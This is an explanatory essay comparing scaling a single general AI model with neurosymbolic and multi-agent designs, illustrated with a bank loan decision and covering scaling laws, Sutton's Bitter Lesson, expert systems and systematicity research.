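# One large model or a combination of parts: scaling, symbolic reasoning and specialised agents in AI

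## What a single model, a symbolic system and a team of agents are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines for tasks that require intelligence in people, such as reading a document, proving a theorem or driving a car. Developers can train one large neural network, called a single general model, on broad data and have it do the whole task. Scaling means improving such a model by adding parameters, training data and computing power. Developers can also build a compound system by joining several parts, some of which learn from data while others follow rules that a person wrote. Most leading products mix the approaches. ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The current debate is therefore mostly about how much of the work each part should do.

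### Learning in a neural network

A neural network consists of many small calculating units, or neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights (w) and the constant (b) are the network's parameters. During training, the network produces an output for an example, a program measures how far that output is from the desired one, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the weights encode the regularities in the data that helped reduce the error. In an image network, for example, the early layers come to respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces or objects, though no programmer specified either.

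Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large amounts of text. Developers then train them further, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

A network learns statistical patterns this way. After training on ten thousand past loan decisions, it would place the line between approval and refusal near the bank's real limit, without storing that limit in any single weight. The line would be more precise where the network had seen more borderline cases.

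### Symbols, rules and inference

The older approach starts from explicit symbols. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) defined a symbol as a physical pattern that can form part of a larger expression. They defined a symbol system as a machine that creates, changes, copies and destroys expressions. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, the word "income" in a bank's program designates an applicant's income only because the program's behaviour varies with that figure.

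Newell and Simon described problem solving as search. Stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. In chess the test is easy to write because checkmate has an exact definition, but no one knows how to generate only winning moves. So a program must try alternatives and estimate which look promising.

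Inference derives new expressions from those the system already holds. SACON, a program of the late 1970s that advised engineers on structural analysis, used rules such as this one: if the material is a metal, the tolerable error is between 5 and 30 percent, the stress measure exceeds 0.9 and the load will repeat between 1,000 and 10,000 times, then metal fatigue is one of the stress behaviours. The program worked backwards from a conclusion it needed. It looked for rules that would establish that conclusion, took their conditions as new goals, and asked the user when no rule could supply an answer.

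A symbolic component is any part that applies stated rules to explicit symbols, such as a logic program, planner, solver or proof checker. A neurosymbolic system divides the work between a neural network and a symbolic component.

### Agents and tools

A language model on its own turns text into text. An agent is a model that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools, such as a web browser, a database or a calculator. The software around the model is called the harness, or "scaffolding" in the *International AI Safety Report*. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

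A multi-agent system has several agents that divide a task or exchange messages about it. Marvin Minsky's "society of mind" was a forerunner of this arrangement. An orchestrator, which may be a model or an ordinary program, often assigns the work and combines the results. The agents can all use the same set of weights, each with its own instructions, tools and record of what has happened so far.

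### One loan decided in three ways

Suppose a bank refuses a loan when monthly debt payments exceed 40% of monthly income. An applicant earns 3,000 a month and pays 1,350 on existing debts. The ratio is 1,350 / 3,000 = 45%, so the bank should refuse the loan.

With a single model, the bank feeds in the pay slips, the bank statements and an instruction, and the model returns "refuse". The instruction may state the 40% limit, but the model applies it through the same weights it uses for everything else. The bank can test the model on thousands of past cases and count its errors, but it cannot point to a line of code that prevents an approval at 45%. The model can take account of anything in the documents, including a letter about a pay cut that doesn't fit any field on a form. Training the network directly on pairs of documents and decisions, with no hand-designed stages in between, is called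 end-to-end learning.

In a neurosymbolic version, a network extracts two figures from the documents and a short program refuses the loan if payments / income > 0.40. Given 1,350 and 3,000, the program refuses every time, and anyone who can read the rule can check why. But if the network misreads 1,350 as 1,150, the ratio comes to 38.3% and the program approves the loan, even though its logic is correct. The rule also complicates training. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, explained in the Communications of the ACM article *Neurosymbolic AI* that the usual algorithm requires every module to be differentiable, so that errors at the output can flow back and correct earlier parameters. A hard threshold blocks that flow because a small change in income usually has no effect on the decision, but flips it at the threshold. Researchers have several ways to get round this, such as replacing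 the threshold with a smooth approximation during training.

In a team of agents, one agent extracts the figures, a second checks for fraud by comparing the pay slips with the deposits in the bank statements and looking up the employer, and a third receives both findings and decides. Each agent has a narrower job than the single model, and the messages between them leave a record that an auditor can read. But the team can fail in more places. For example, the fraud agent may notice a mismatch but describe it so vaguely that the deciding agent overlooks it. The deciding agent could get from 1,350 and 3,000 to a refusal either by relying on its weights or by calling the same short program as the neurosymbolic version.

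### Two meanings of "modular"

People call both the neurosymbolic version and the team of agents modular, but the term doesn't distinguish between two independent choices. A developer chooses whether the parts are learned or programmed, and whether the system has one decision-maker or several. A decision-maker here is a part that has its own view of the case and chooses for itself what to do next. The loan example could use any of the four combinations.

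| | One decision-maker | Several decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| All parts learned | One network takes in the documents and answers | Language-model agents extract, check for fraud and decide |
| Some parts programmed | A network extracts the figures and a written rule decides | Agents extract and check for fraud, and a written rule enforces the 40% limit |

Adding a written rule and using several agents are separate choices, and evidence for one is little evidence for the other. If the written rule cuts the bank's errors, three agents might still do no better than one. Three agents might also catch more fraud than one without any of them needing a rule. If an experiment adds both at once, researchers cannot tell which of them helped.

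### Why a mixture of experts is still one model

Many large language models use a design misleadingly called a mixture of experts. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4*, for example, has 128 experts and activates 4 of them for each token, using about 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters. The aim is to get the capacity of a large network with the computation of a smaller one.

The experts are blocks of neurons inside the network's layers. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, set out the standard arithmetic. For an input x, a small router network scores all N experts in a layer, keeps the few with the highest scores and gives each a weight g. The output of the layer is the weighted sum

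y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

where g is zero for every expert that the router left out. The sum then goes on to the next layer, where another router makes a fresh selection. No expert ever receives the loan application as a task or returns a verdict on it.

Researchers disagree about what the experts specialise in. Herbst and colleagues labelled hundreds of them automatically and concluded that they perform fine-grained operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than cover whole subjects such as biology. *RouterInterp* (2026) compares routing across the sections of the Pile, a large text collection, and finds that some experts respond strongly to particular sections, but that the overall pattern is evidence against a match between experts and sections. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng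 and colleagues (2026) studied single neurons in six models and picked out the 6.25% that contributed most on texts from a given domain, such as medicine or code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared only 15–24%, against about 6% by chance. So there is specialisation by subject, but it is spread across the experts, and each expert serves several domains.

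This disagreement does not affect the classification. Even if one expert handled only finance, its output would still be a term in a sum, and it would have no instructions, memory or tools of its own. A mixture of experts therefore belongs in the top left cell of the table. Three agents belong on the right even if they share a single set of weights.

### From symbolic programs to networks with tools

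Newell and Simon traced the symbolic programme back to the formal logic of Frege, Whitehead and Russell, and dated its working form to 1956, when list processing gave computers structures of symbols that could refer to other symbols. They proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They presented this as a hypothesis that evidence could disprove. Part of their own evidence for it was that no rival theory was specific enough to test, though large neural networks have since provided a rival.

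In the 1970s and 1980s the programme's practical form was the expert system, a collection of rules taken from specialists. The best-known was MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) noted that these systems focused sharply on a single task, and that their explicit knowledge often did not cover its own limits. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's designers regretted how inflexible it was to put all knowledge into rules and tables.

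Rules also took a long time to write. In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, Bennett and Engelmore estimated that each of SACON's first 170 rules took about four hours to formulate and implement, or about 680 hours in all. A later program on blood-clotting disorders, CLOT, needed only about one hour per rule. Better software tools explain part of the difference, but CLOT was also a prototype. Its roughly 60 rules came from a third-year medical student, and no expert physician had yet refined them. The most ambitious attempt to write knowledge down by hand, Doug Lenat's Cyc, began in 1984 with common-sense statements such as "a daughter is a child". It now holds more than 25 million axioms, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told *Nature*, which first published the article, that turning common sense into mathematics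 was almost surely a bad idea because everyday rules have so many exceptions.

Neural networks had existed since the 1950s, but for decades researchers lacked the data and computing power to train large ones. Graphics processors, developed for video games, changed that, and during the 2010s large networks far outperformed earlier methods at recognising faces and speech and translating text. Forbus's *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective* lists the weaknesses of these networks: small changes to an input could produce wildly different outputs, errors were hard to explain, and training took huge amounts of data. A person would have to live about 6,800 years to see as many games of Go as the program AlphaGo did. Meanwhile, symbolic methods did well in narrower roles. Forbus describes Amazon engineers using a model checker, a program that searches through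 the possible sequences of events in a design, to find bugs that appeared only after more than 30 steps.

Language models later brought symbolic tools back into use. In the Program-Aided Language approach, a model translates a question into Python code, an interpreter runs the code, and the model states the result in words. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, count such tool use as neurosymbolic, along with AlphaGo and much industrial software in which hand-written code surrounds a learned component. They add that a correct tool does not make the whole system reliable, since the model still has to choose the right tool and use its output correctly. This definition is broad enough to include a chatbot with a calculator, so one can tell little from the label alone about how much the symbolic part contributes.

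### Where the camps part

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to reach human-level intelligence, and the vast majority said no. The survey measured opinion, and some prominent researchers disagree with the majority. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, thinks that adding hand-crafted symbolic elements is probably a mistake. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that networks need them. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist, uses whichever methods make her robots better.

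The three approaches can be compared on accuracy and cost, using the loan as an example. For accuracy, the question is whether a written rule improves a strong model's decisions, or whether the model already applies the 40% limit so reliably that the rule adds nothing. A single rule costs little, but a rulebook for all of a bank's lending needs people to write and maintain it. A large model uses computing power on every case, and a team of agents uses more. A fair test of one agent against several must give both the same computing budget.

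On transparency, the camps disagree about whether the messages between agents, or a model's own written reasoning, show what actually produced the decision. A separate question is whether the bank owes the applicant a reason at all, or whether a good enough record of predicting who will repay can replace one. The last disagreement is about safety. A program that blocks every approval above 40% gives a firm guarantee about the figures it receives, but people disagree about how useful that guarantee is when a neural network supplies the figures.

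## The case for scaling one general model

The argument for a single general model starts from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) claimed that over 70 years of research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human expertise "by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add expert knowledge of the task. But within a few years much more computing power becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes the program built on expert knowledge.

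### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton gave four examples. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods based on human understanding of the game, and they objected that "brute force" was not a general strategy. Go followed the same course about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.

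In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants who built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to entrants who used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation. Deep learning later reduced the role of human knowledge further. Early computer vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Modern networks have little built-in structure beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

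In Sutton's view, these cases show that built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning. He thought those two methods could make use of almost any amount of computation. He advised researchers to build in only the means of discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

This advice leaves room for some symbolic components. The 1997 chess program learned very little. It relied on search in Newell and Simon's sense, and more computing power made it stronger. Sutton's history is evidence mainly against expertise that people write in by hand, such as a long rulebook for lending.

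Four successes chosen in hindsight also cannot show how often built-in knowledge has lasted. *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) offers AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, as a counterexample. AlphaStar began by learning from 987,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. A version without the human strategies played much worse than AlphaStar, and worse than human amateurs. Velasquez and colleagues concede that longer training might have closed the gap. AlphaStar also took its human knowledge from these games rather than from handwritten rules, so it resembles a language model more than an expert system.

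### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many developers cite *The Bitter Lesson* in support of ever larger language models, though the essay never mentions them. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, who wrote the essay, treated it as an open question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He agreed that they use massive computation and improve with it, but said they also build in human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He left open whether they will reach the limits of that text. But he expected systems that learn from their own experience to appear, and thought these could perform much better. If they did, that would be another instance of the bitter lesson, because systems that learn from experience would have overtaken language models that rely on human knowledge.

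Sutton also objected that language models have no real goal. A model that imitates text learns what a person would say in a given situation, which he thinks differs from learning what will happen if the model acts. In ordinary use, the model gets no feedback on whether its reply was right. Patel answered that models do predict the next token, and training corrects those predictions. He added that a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. He considered mathematics a special case because a machine can compute what follows from mathematical assumptions but has to learn how the physical world behaves.

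Both men expected learning from experience to matter a great deal, but they disagreed about whether a language model is a good starting point. Patel argued that imitation lets a model get some answers right, which gives later training something to reward. Sutton said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it, though he admitted he was speculating about why. Current training supports Patel on one point, because developers give a model a goal and a standard of correctness when they reward it for answers that a program can verify. Sutton's complaint that models don't learn during use still applies to any model whose weights stay fixed after release.

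### How error falls with size and data

Scaling laws quantify the general argument for computation by predicting a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. L is the average loss over many tokens.

The best-known law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla. Its researchers trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

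L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because the next word cannot always be predicted from the text before it. A/N^a is the extra loss from a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from finite data. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

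*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, gives the original fitted values as E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, a = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and b = 0.2849. With a rounded to 0.34, doubling the parameters multiplies the model-size term by

1/2^0.34 ≈ 0.79

which is a cut of about 21%. Doubling the data cuts the data term by about 18%. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives the following losses for it and for larger versions:

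| | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Twice the parameters | 0.067 | 0.142 | 1.903 |
| Twice the data | 0.085 | 0.117 | 1.895 |
| Twice both | 0.067 | 0.117 | 1.877 |

Doubling the parameters lowers the total loss by less than 1%, because most of the loss comes from E. Halving the model-size term would take nearly eight times as many parameters. Returns diminish smoothly, which attracts developers because they can train small models, fit the curve and estimate the gain from a larger model before paying for it.

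The formula also shows how to divide a budget. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with C fixed, a larger model must train on less text. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best division:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

At this point, shifting a little of the budget from model size to data, or the other way, no longer helps.

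### What later work revised

The Chinchilla law of 2022 corrected a 2020 law that had favoured much larger models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the earlier law did so because its researchers extrapolated from the early stages of training instead of from finished runs. GPT-3 and Gopher, both from that period, were trained on only 1 to 2 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The 2022 result showed that developers should have been adding training text instead of parameters.

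Many developers then took 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb. That ratio is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will use a model to answer millions of questions also pays for every answer, so it may train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends, accepting a higher training cost for the same loss in order to spend less on each answer.

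The constants are also less certain than they look when given to four decimal places. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard fitting procedure, which runs an optimiser from every point on a grid of starting values (4,500 in the original version) and keeps the best fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* repeated the fit on 240 data points and found that the precision of the data exponent, b, made a big difference. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises Chinchilla's data term from 0.142 to 0.163, a larger change than the gain from doubling the parameters. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of the 2022 methods, which fits a parabola to the losses of models trained on equal budgets. It also shows that the formula's constants shift when researchers fit the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss.

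The best model size also depends on the data. For Gopher's training budget, the 2022 formula recommended 40 billion parameters on one collection of web text. On another collection, C4, a different method from the same 2022 paper recommended 73 billion, as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out. The choice makes little difference, since the formula's predicted losses for 40 and 70 billion parameters on that budget differ by only about 0.003. When the 2023 paper refitted the formula to C4, it set the exponents a and b equal and got 0.353 for both. Near-equal exponents keep the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant as budgets grow, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains.

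The formula also fits other kinds of model, but with different constants. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted it to diffusion models, which generate text by gradually refining a whole passage. The exponents were similar, but the best division of the budget used 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's, with a correspondingly smaller model.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing power grew. This matters because developers most want to predict their largest and most expensive runs. The law is good evidence that size and data bring steady gains over the range researchers have measured. But it only predicts loss on text, and doesn't show how far that loss must fall before a model can approve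 loans reliably.

### Why one network might beat a chain of parts

There are also engineering reasons to give the whole task to one network. A system split into parts can lose information when one part passes its results to another. In the neurosymbolic version of the bank, the network passes two figures to a program. Suppose 100 applicants all have a debt ratio of 38%, and 10 of them enclosed a letter announcing a pay cut. The program must treat all 100 alike, so it either approves 10 risky loans or refuses 90 sound ones. A model that reads the letters can tell the two groups apart. The best possible decision from the full documents is always at least as good as the best from a summary, because anyone with the documents can also produce the summary. With limited training data, though, a network may learn from irrelevant details, such as the typeface of a pay slip, that passing only a few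 figures between parts would keep out.

Separately trained parts also optimise the wrong thing. On an income of 3,000, the 40% limit falls at payments of 1,200. A network trained only to copy figures is penalised equally for an error of 20 at 600 and at 1,190, but only the second error can change the decision. If the bank trains the extraction and the decision together, errors in the final decision are used to adjust the extraction, which then improves most where its mistakes affect the decision. Developers of end-to-end driving systems make the same argument. However, joint training may shift the number passed between the parts away from the applicant's actual payments and towards whatever helps the final decision, so that an auditor can no longer read it as a payment.

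Hand-written knowledge can also limit improvement. Each of SACON's rules took hours of work, and cheaper processors don't lower the cost of an expert's time. Someone has to notice each new exception to a lending rule and write it down, whereas a learned model can pick it up from more examples. This limit matters little where the knowledge is short and settled, such as the arithmetic showing that 1,350 is more than 40% of 3,000, which more data would not improve.

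One model can also transfer skills between tasks. A network that has learned to read tables in invoices needs fewer examples to learn to read pay slips, and an improvement in its reading helps with both. Symbolic knowledge can be reused too. Velasquez and colleagues give the example of knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between things. Developers can build a graph for one problem and reuse it for another, and users can read it and add to it. But with a single network, no one has to decide beforehand which facts the tasks share.

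### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the best score at 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 142.3 for o1 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the model of that name a score of 167. The best score rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 16 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

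Progress has been fast and has not slowed, but the index cannot separate the effect of scale from other changes because it compares finished products. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long chain of thought before answering, which GPT-4 did not do. Later models received more of this training, reason for longer and use tools such as web search and code interpreters. To isolate the effect of model size, researchers would have to train a small and a large model by the same recipe, then test both with the same reasoning budget and tools. The Chinchilla experiments did something similar for the loss on text, but comparing GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra does not isolate size.

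How well the index supports scaling therefore depends on what "scaling" means. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning turn more computation into better answers, so they fit Sutton's claim about general methods. Their gains are weak evidence about whether more parameters and more text would have been enough by themselves. A code interpreter is a symbolic component, so any gain from running code supports the case for a mixed system.

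### Cost, concentration and energy

Velasquez and colleagues object to the cost of scaling. They cite an estimate of $191 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, far more than researchers outside the large technology companies can afford. Those companies tend to keep their best models closed, so outsiders cannot properly inspect them either. Velasquez told the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) that AI had once been "a much more level playing field". The objection holds even if scaling works perfectly, because it concerns who controls the result. Models with published weights partly address it, since a university can adapt a model it could not afford to train, but the university still depends on a company's decision to publish.

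The paper's figures on energy are weaker. Velasquez and colleagues attribute up to 3.7% of global greenhouse emissions to data centres used for AI. Their source dates from June 2023, when AI was a small part of what data centres did, so the figure looks much too high for AI alone. They also compare the 1,287 megawatt-hours needed to train GPT-3 with the 3.15 megawatt-hours a human brain uses over 18 years at about 20 watts, a ratio of about 400 to 1. But a company can run many copies of a model after training it once, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. A fair comparison would spread the training energy over all the users and add the energy spent on answering them.

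Velasquez and colleagues make a better point about how energy use grows. For decades, each new generation of computer chips had more transistors, but the transistors also shrank in a way that kept power per unit of area roughly constant. The researchers see no similar offset in AI, where they estimate that parameter counts double about every six months, compared with every two years for transistors under Moore's law. Developers can reduce the energy needed for each answer by using a mixture of experts or a small model trained on extra text, but they can then use the savings for a still larger model.

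As a remedy, Velasquez and colleagues propose replacing some of the data and parameters with symbolic knowledge. In one of their examples, a system for predicting an off-road vehicle's motion included the equations of conservation laws. It matched the best earlier system with 1% of the training data and 96.9% fewer parameters. In another, a 7-billion-parameter language model worked with a 2-billion-parameter statistical model that enforced logical constraints on its text. Human judges rated the combination more than 30% better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on text quality and adherence to the constraints. Both tasks suited the method, since the equations of motion were already known and a program could enforce the constraints. Neither result shows that a small system could replace a large one across the wide range of tasks people give chatbots.

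Text may also run out. If the supply stopped at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the scaling law's data term would stay at 0.142 however large the model became, and the loss could never fall below 1.836. Developers have since found far more text than that, but the same limit applies to any fixed supply. Reinforcement learning offers a way around it in fields where a program can check the answers, because the model generates its own attempts, but many fields have no such program. Although their title includes the word "antithesis", Velasquez and colleagues argue only against relying on scale alone, and they conclude that neurosymbolic AI is complementary to scaling.

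### The 2025 survey of AI researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked respondents to its survey how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The question did not name neural networks. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

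AAAI (2025) published the results that March in a panel report on the future of AI research. The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Some 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment, and just over half were in North America. The respondents chose to take part, and few can have worked on the largest training runs. Researchers at the big laboratories know those runs better, but they have money at stake in the answer. Fortune (2025) contrasted the survey with a statement by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AGI could come as early as 2026, and noted that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, shared the majority's doubts about scaling language models.

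The AAAI survey also found that 61.8% of those who answered thought human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques. Only about 260 people, slightly more than 55% of the respondents, chose to answer the questions on reasoning. It is also unclear what "50% symbolic" would mean for a model that writes and runs a short program, since the share could be measured by lines of code, computing time or the proportion of correct answers that depend on the program.

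Since then the best score on Epoch's index has reached 167, and models have made large gains in mathematics and on the ARC-AGI puzzles. These gains show that it was wrong to read the survey as a sign that progress was about to stall, but they do not refute what the respondents said, because there is no agreed test for AGI and "current approaches" has no fixed meaning. Respondents who took the phrase to mean adding parameters and text could point out that the new models also depend on reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools. Respondents who already counted those methods as current in early 2025, when o1 was available, have more reason to reconsider.

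## The case for joining neural networks to symbolic reasoning

Many researchers who doubt that scaling is enough want to give part of the work to explicit rules. Belle and Marcus (2026) argue for this in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, but they do not want to return to purely symbolic AI. Even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels can take 2^256 forms, so no one can write a rule for each, and they leave such tasks to neural networks. But they think networks alone have weaknesses that more data may never fix. Networks need very many examples, do not easily absorb expert knowledge, cannot explain their predictions, sometimes break known constraints, and often fail when conditions change.

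Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb, who have published on neurosymbolic systems since at least 2003, make similar arguments. The oldest of these arguments concerns language.

### Recombining known words

A person who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog", even when hearing it for the first time. Philosophers call this ability systematicity. Symbolic systems have it automatically, because the expressions chased(dog, cat) and chased(cat, dog) have the same form and any rule about chasing applies to both. A neural network whose training text contained only the first sentence might handle that sentence well and the second badly.

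Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, turned this into an argument about the human mind. They held that thoughts have a combinatorial syntax and semantics, so people build complex thoughts from simpler ones, and the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. Because neural networks need not have this structure, Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that they were poor models of the mind. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, puts the challenge as a dilemma. A network theory that cannot explain systematicity fails as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a symbol system is not an alternative to a symbolic theory.

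The practical question for an engineer is whether training alone can make a network systematic. Whether the network has built a symbol system inside itself doesn't matter, as long as its answers are right. Lake and Baroni (2023) tested the practical question directly in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They gave 25 people 14 examples of an invented language whose instructions stood for rows of coloured circles. Some words meant a colour and others an operation on the colours. The participants then answered 10 new instructions, and 80.7% of their answers followed the rules exactly.

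Lake and Baroni gave the same test to a transformer, the standard network design behind language models, with no symbolic parts. They had trained it on a long series of small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. Because the words changed meaning from task to task, the network had to work out each meaning from the examples. It answered 82.4% of the new instructions correctly. On instructions whose answers were longer than any in the examples, it scored 77.8% and people scored 72.5%.

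The networks matched people closely partly because the researchers mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers, at roughly the rate people made them. The best network made no mistakes when it gave its most likely answer each time. The method also brought the error rate below 1% on standard benchmark tests with new words and new combinations of words, but not on those with new sentence structures.

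These results refute the claim that an ordinary network cannot behave systematically. They are weaker evidence against symbolic knowledge, because a program with explicit grammars generated the training tasks. Large language models may not need such a program. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that the same ability emerges in language models when the examples are in the prompt, even though ordinary training on such examples does not produce it. The researchers say they don't know exactly why predicting the next word should have this effect.

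Belle and Marcus claim that networks struggle with composite reasoning, citing a 2018 paper, also by Lake and Baroni, on recurrent networks, an older design. The 2023 results make that evidence look dated. The remaining argument is that symbolic rules offer more certainty, because a rule covers every new combination by its form, while developers can only test a network on a sample of them.

### Learning from less data

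A rule can also replace examples. Suppose a system has to rank 100 towers of blocks by height, which gives 4,950 pairs to compare. If the system knows that "taller than" is transitive (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C), it can infer the rest from the 99 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking.

Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI: Towards Sound Reasoning and Causal Learning*, adds that a system could reuse such a rule elsewhere. In his toy example, a system learns about order from towers and then applies it to handwritten digits, whose images don't show that 7 is greater than 4. He expects each reuse to reduce the data needed for the next task, but he reports no measured reduction for this example.

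The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner answers questions about pictures. One network identifies the objects, another turns the question into a short program, and an ordinary interpreter runs the program. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025) report in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* that it achieved near-perfect results on CLEVR, a set of artificial scenes of simple shapes, and did well on real photographs, with only 10% of the training data.

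However, their survey compares seven neurosymbolic systems with purely neural rivals, and the neurosymbolic system did worse in five cases, by 3.7 to 20 points. The largest gap was in fact-checking, where the neurosymbolic system had learned from a small labelled set and its rival from a large amount of unlabelled text. The neurosymbolic system did better in the other two cases, but in one of them the two systems were scored on different measures. The only clear win was in extracting relations between people, places and organisations from documents. The rivals date from 2020 to 2024, so the comparison does not cover current models. Delvecchio and colleagues also found that researchers often test new neurosymbolic methods on artificial tasks designed to suit them.

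One system in the survey learned the structure of customer-service conversations, and its written rules helped when labelled examples were scarce. As the number of examples grew, a simpler network without rules overtook the system. Sutton described this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson*, but it also suggests that rules can be valuable in fields where data will always be scarce, such as rare diseases.

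### Knowledge that people can read and change

If the bank lowers its debt limit from 40% to 35% of income, a programmer can change one number in the written rule. A network that learned the limit from past decisions needs new examples and more training. If the bank states the limit in a language model's instructions, it can change the number just as easily, but then has to test whether the model follows the new limit.

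People can also use written rules to answer what-if questions. The applicant with an income of 3,000 and payments of 1,350 can calculate that the limit is 1,200 and that she would have to reduce her payments by 150 a month. Garcez wants to make this possible with knowledge that a network has learned by itself. In what he calls the neurosymbolic cycle, developers partly train a network, extract rules from it, reason about those rules, put the corrected rules back into a smaller network and train again. They check the extracted rules for fidelity, meaning how closely they reproduce the network's behaviour.

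Garcez admits that extraction is the main bottleneck and may be impossible with a model as large as a language model. His cycle is therefore a research programme for smaller networks. The benefit is easier to obtain when people write the rules themselves.

### Inference that is correct by construction

An inference rule is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so a chain of sound inferences is reliable at any length. A neural network's small errors, however, accumulate with each step. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 100 steps in a row right only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Garcez therefore proposes translating what a network has learned into rules and reasoning with those. Once a system has the rule that "greater than" is transitive, it can apply the rule to towers of any height.

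This works for transitivity because the rule has no exceptions, but most knowledge about people and business does have them. If ten rules each hold in 95% of cases, independently of one another, all ten will hold together in only about 60% of cases. A program that treats the rules as exact will be wrong about the rest, even if it applies every rule perfectly. Garcez is right that symbolic steps add no error of their own, but they cannot remove the error already in the rules. He suggests attaching confidence values to rules, which means calculating with probabilities again.

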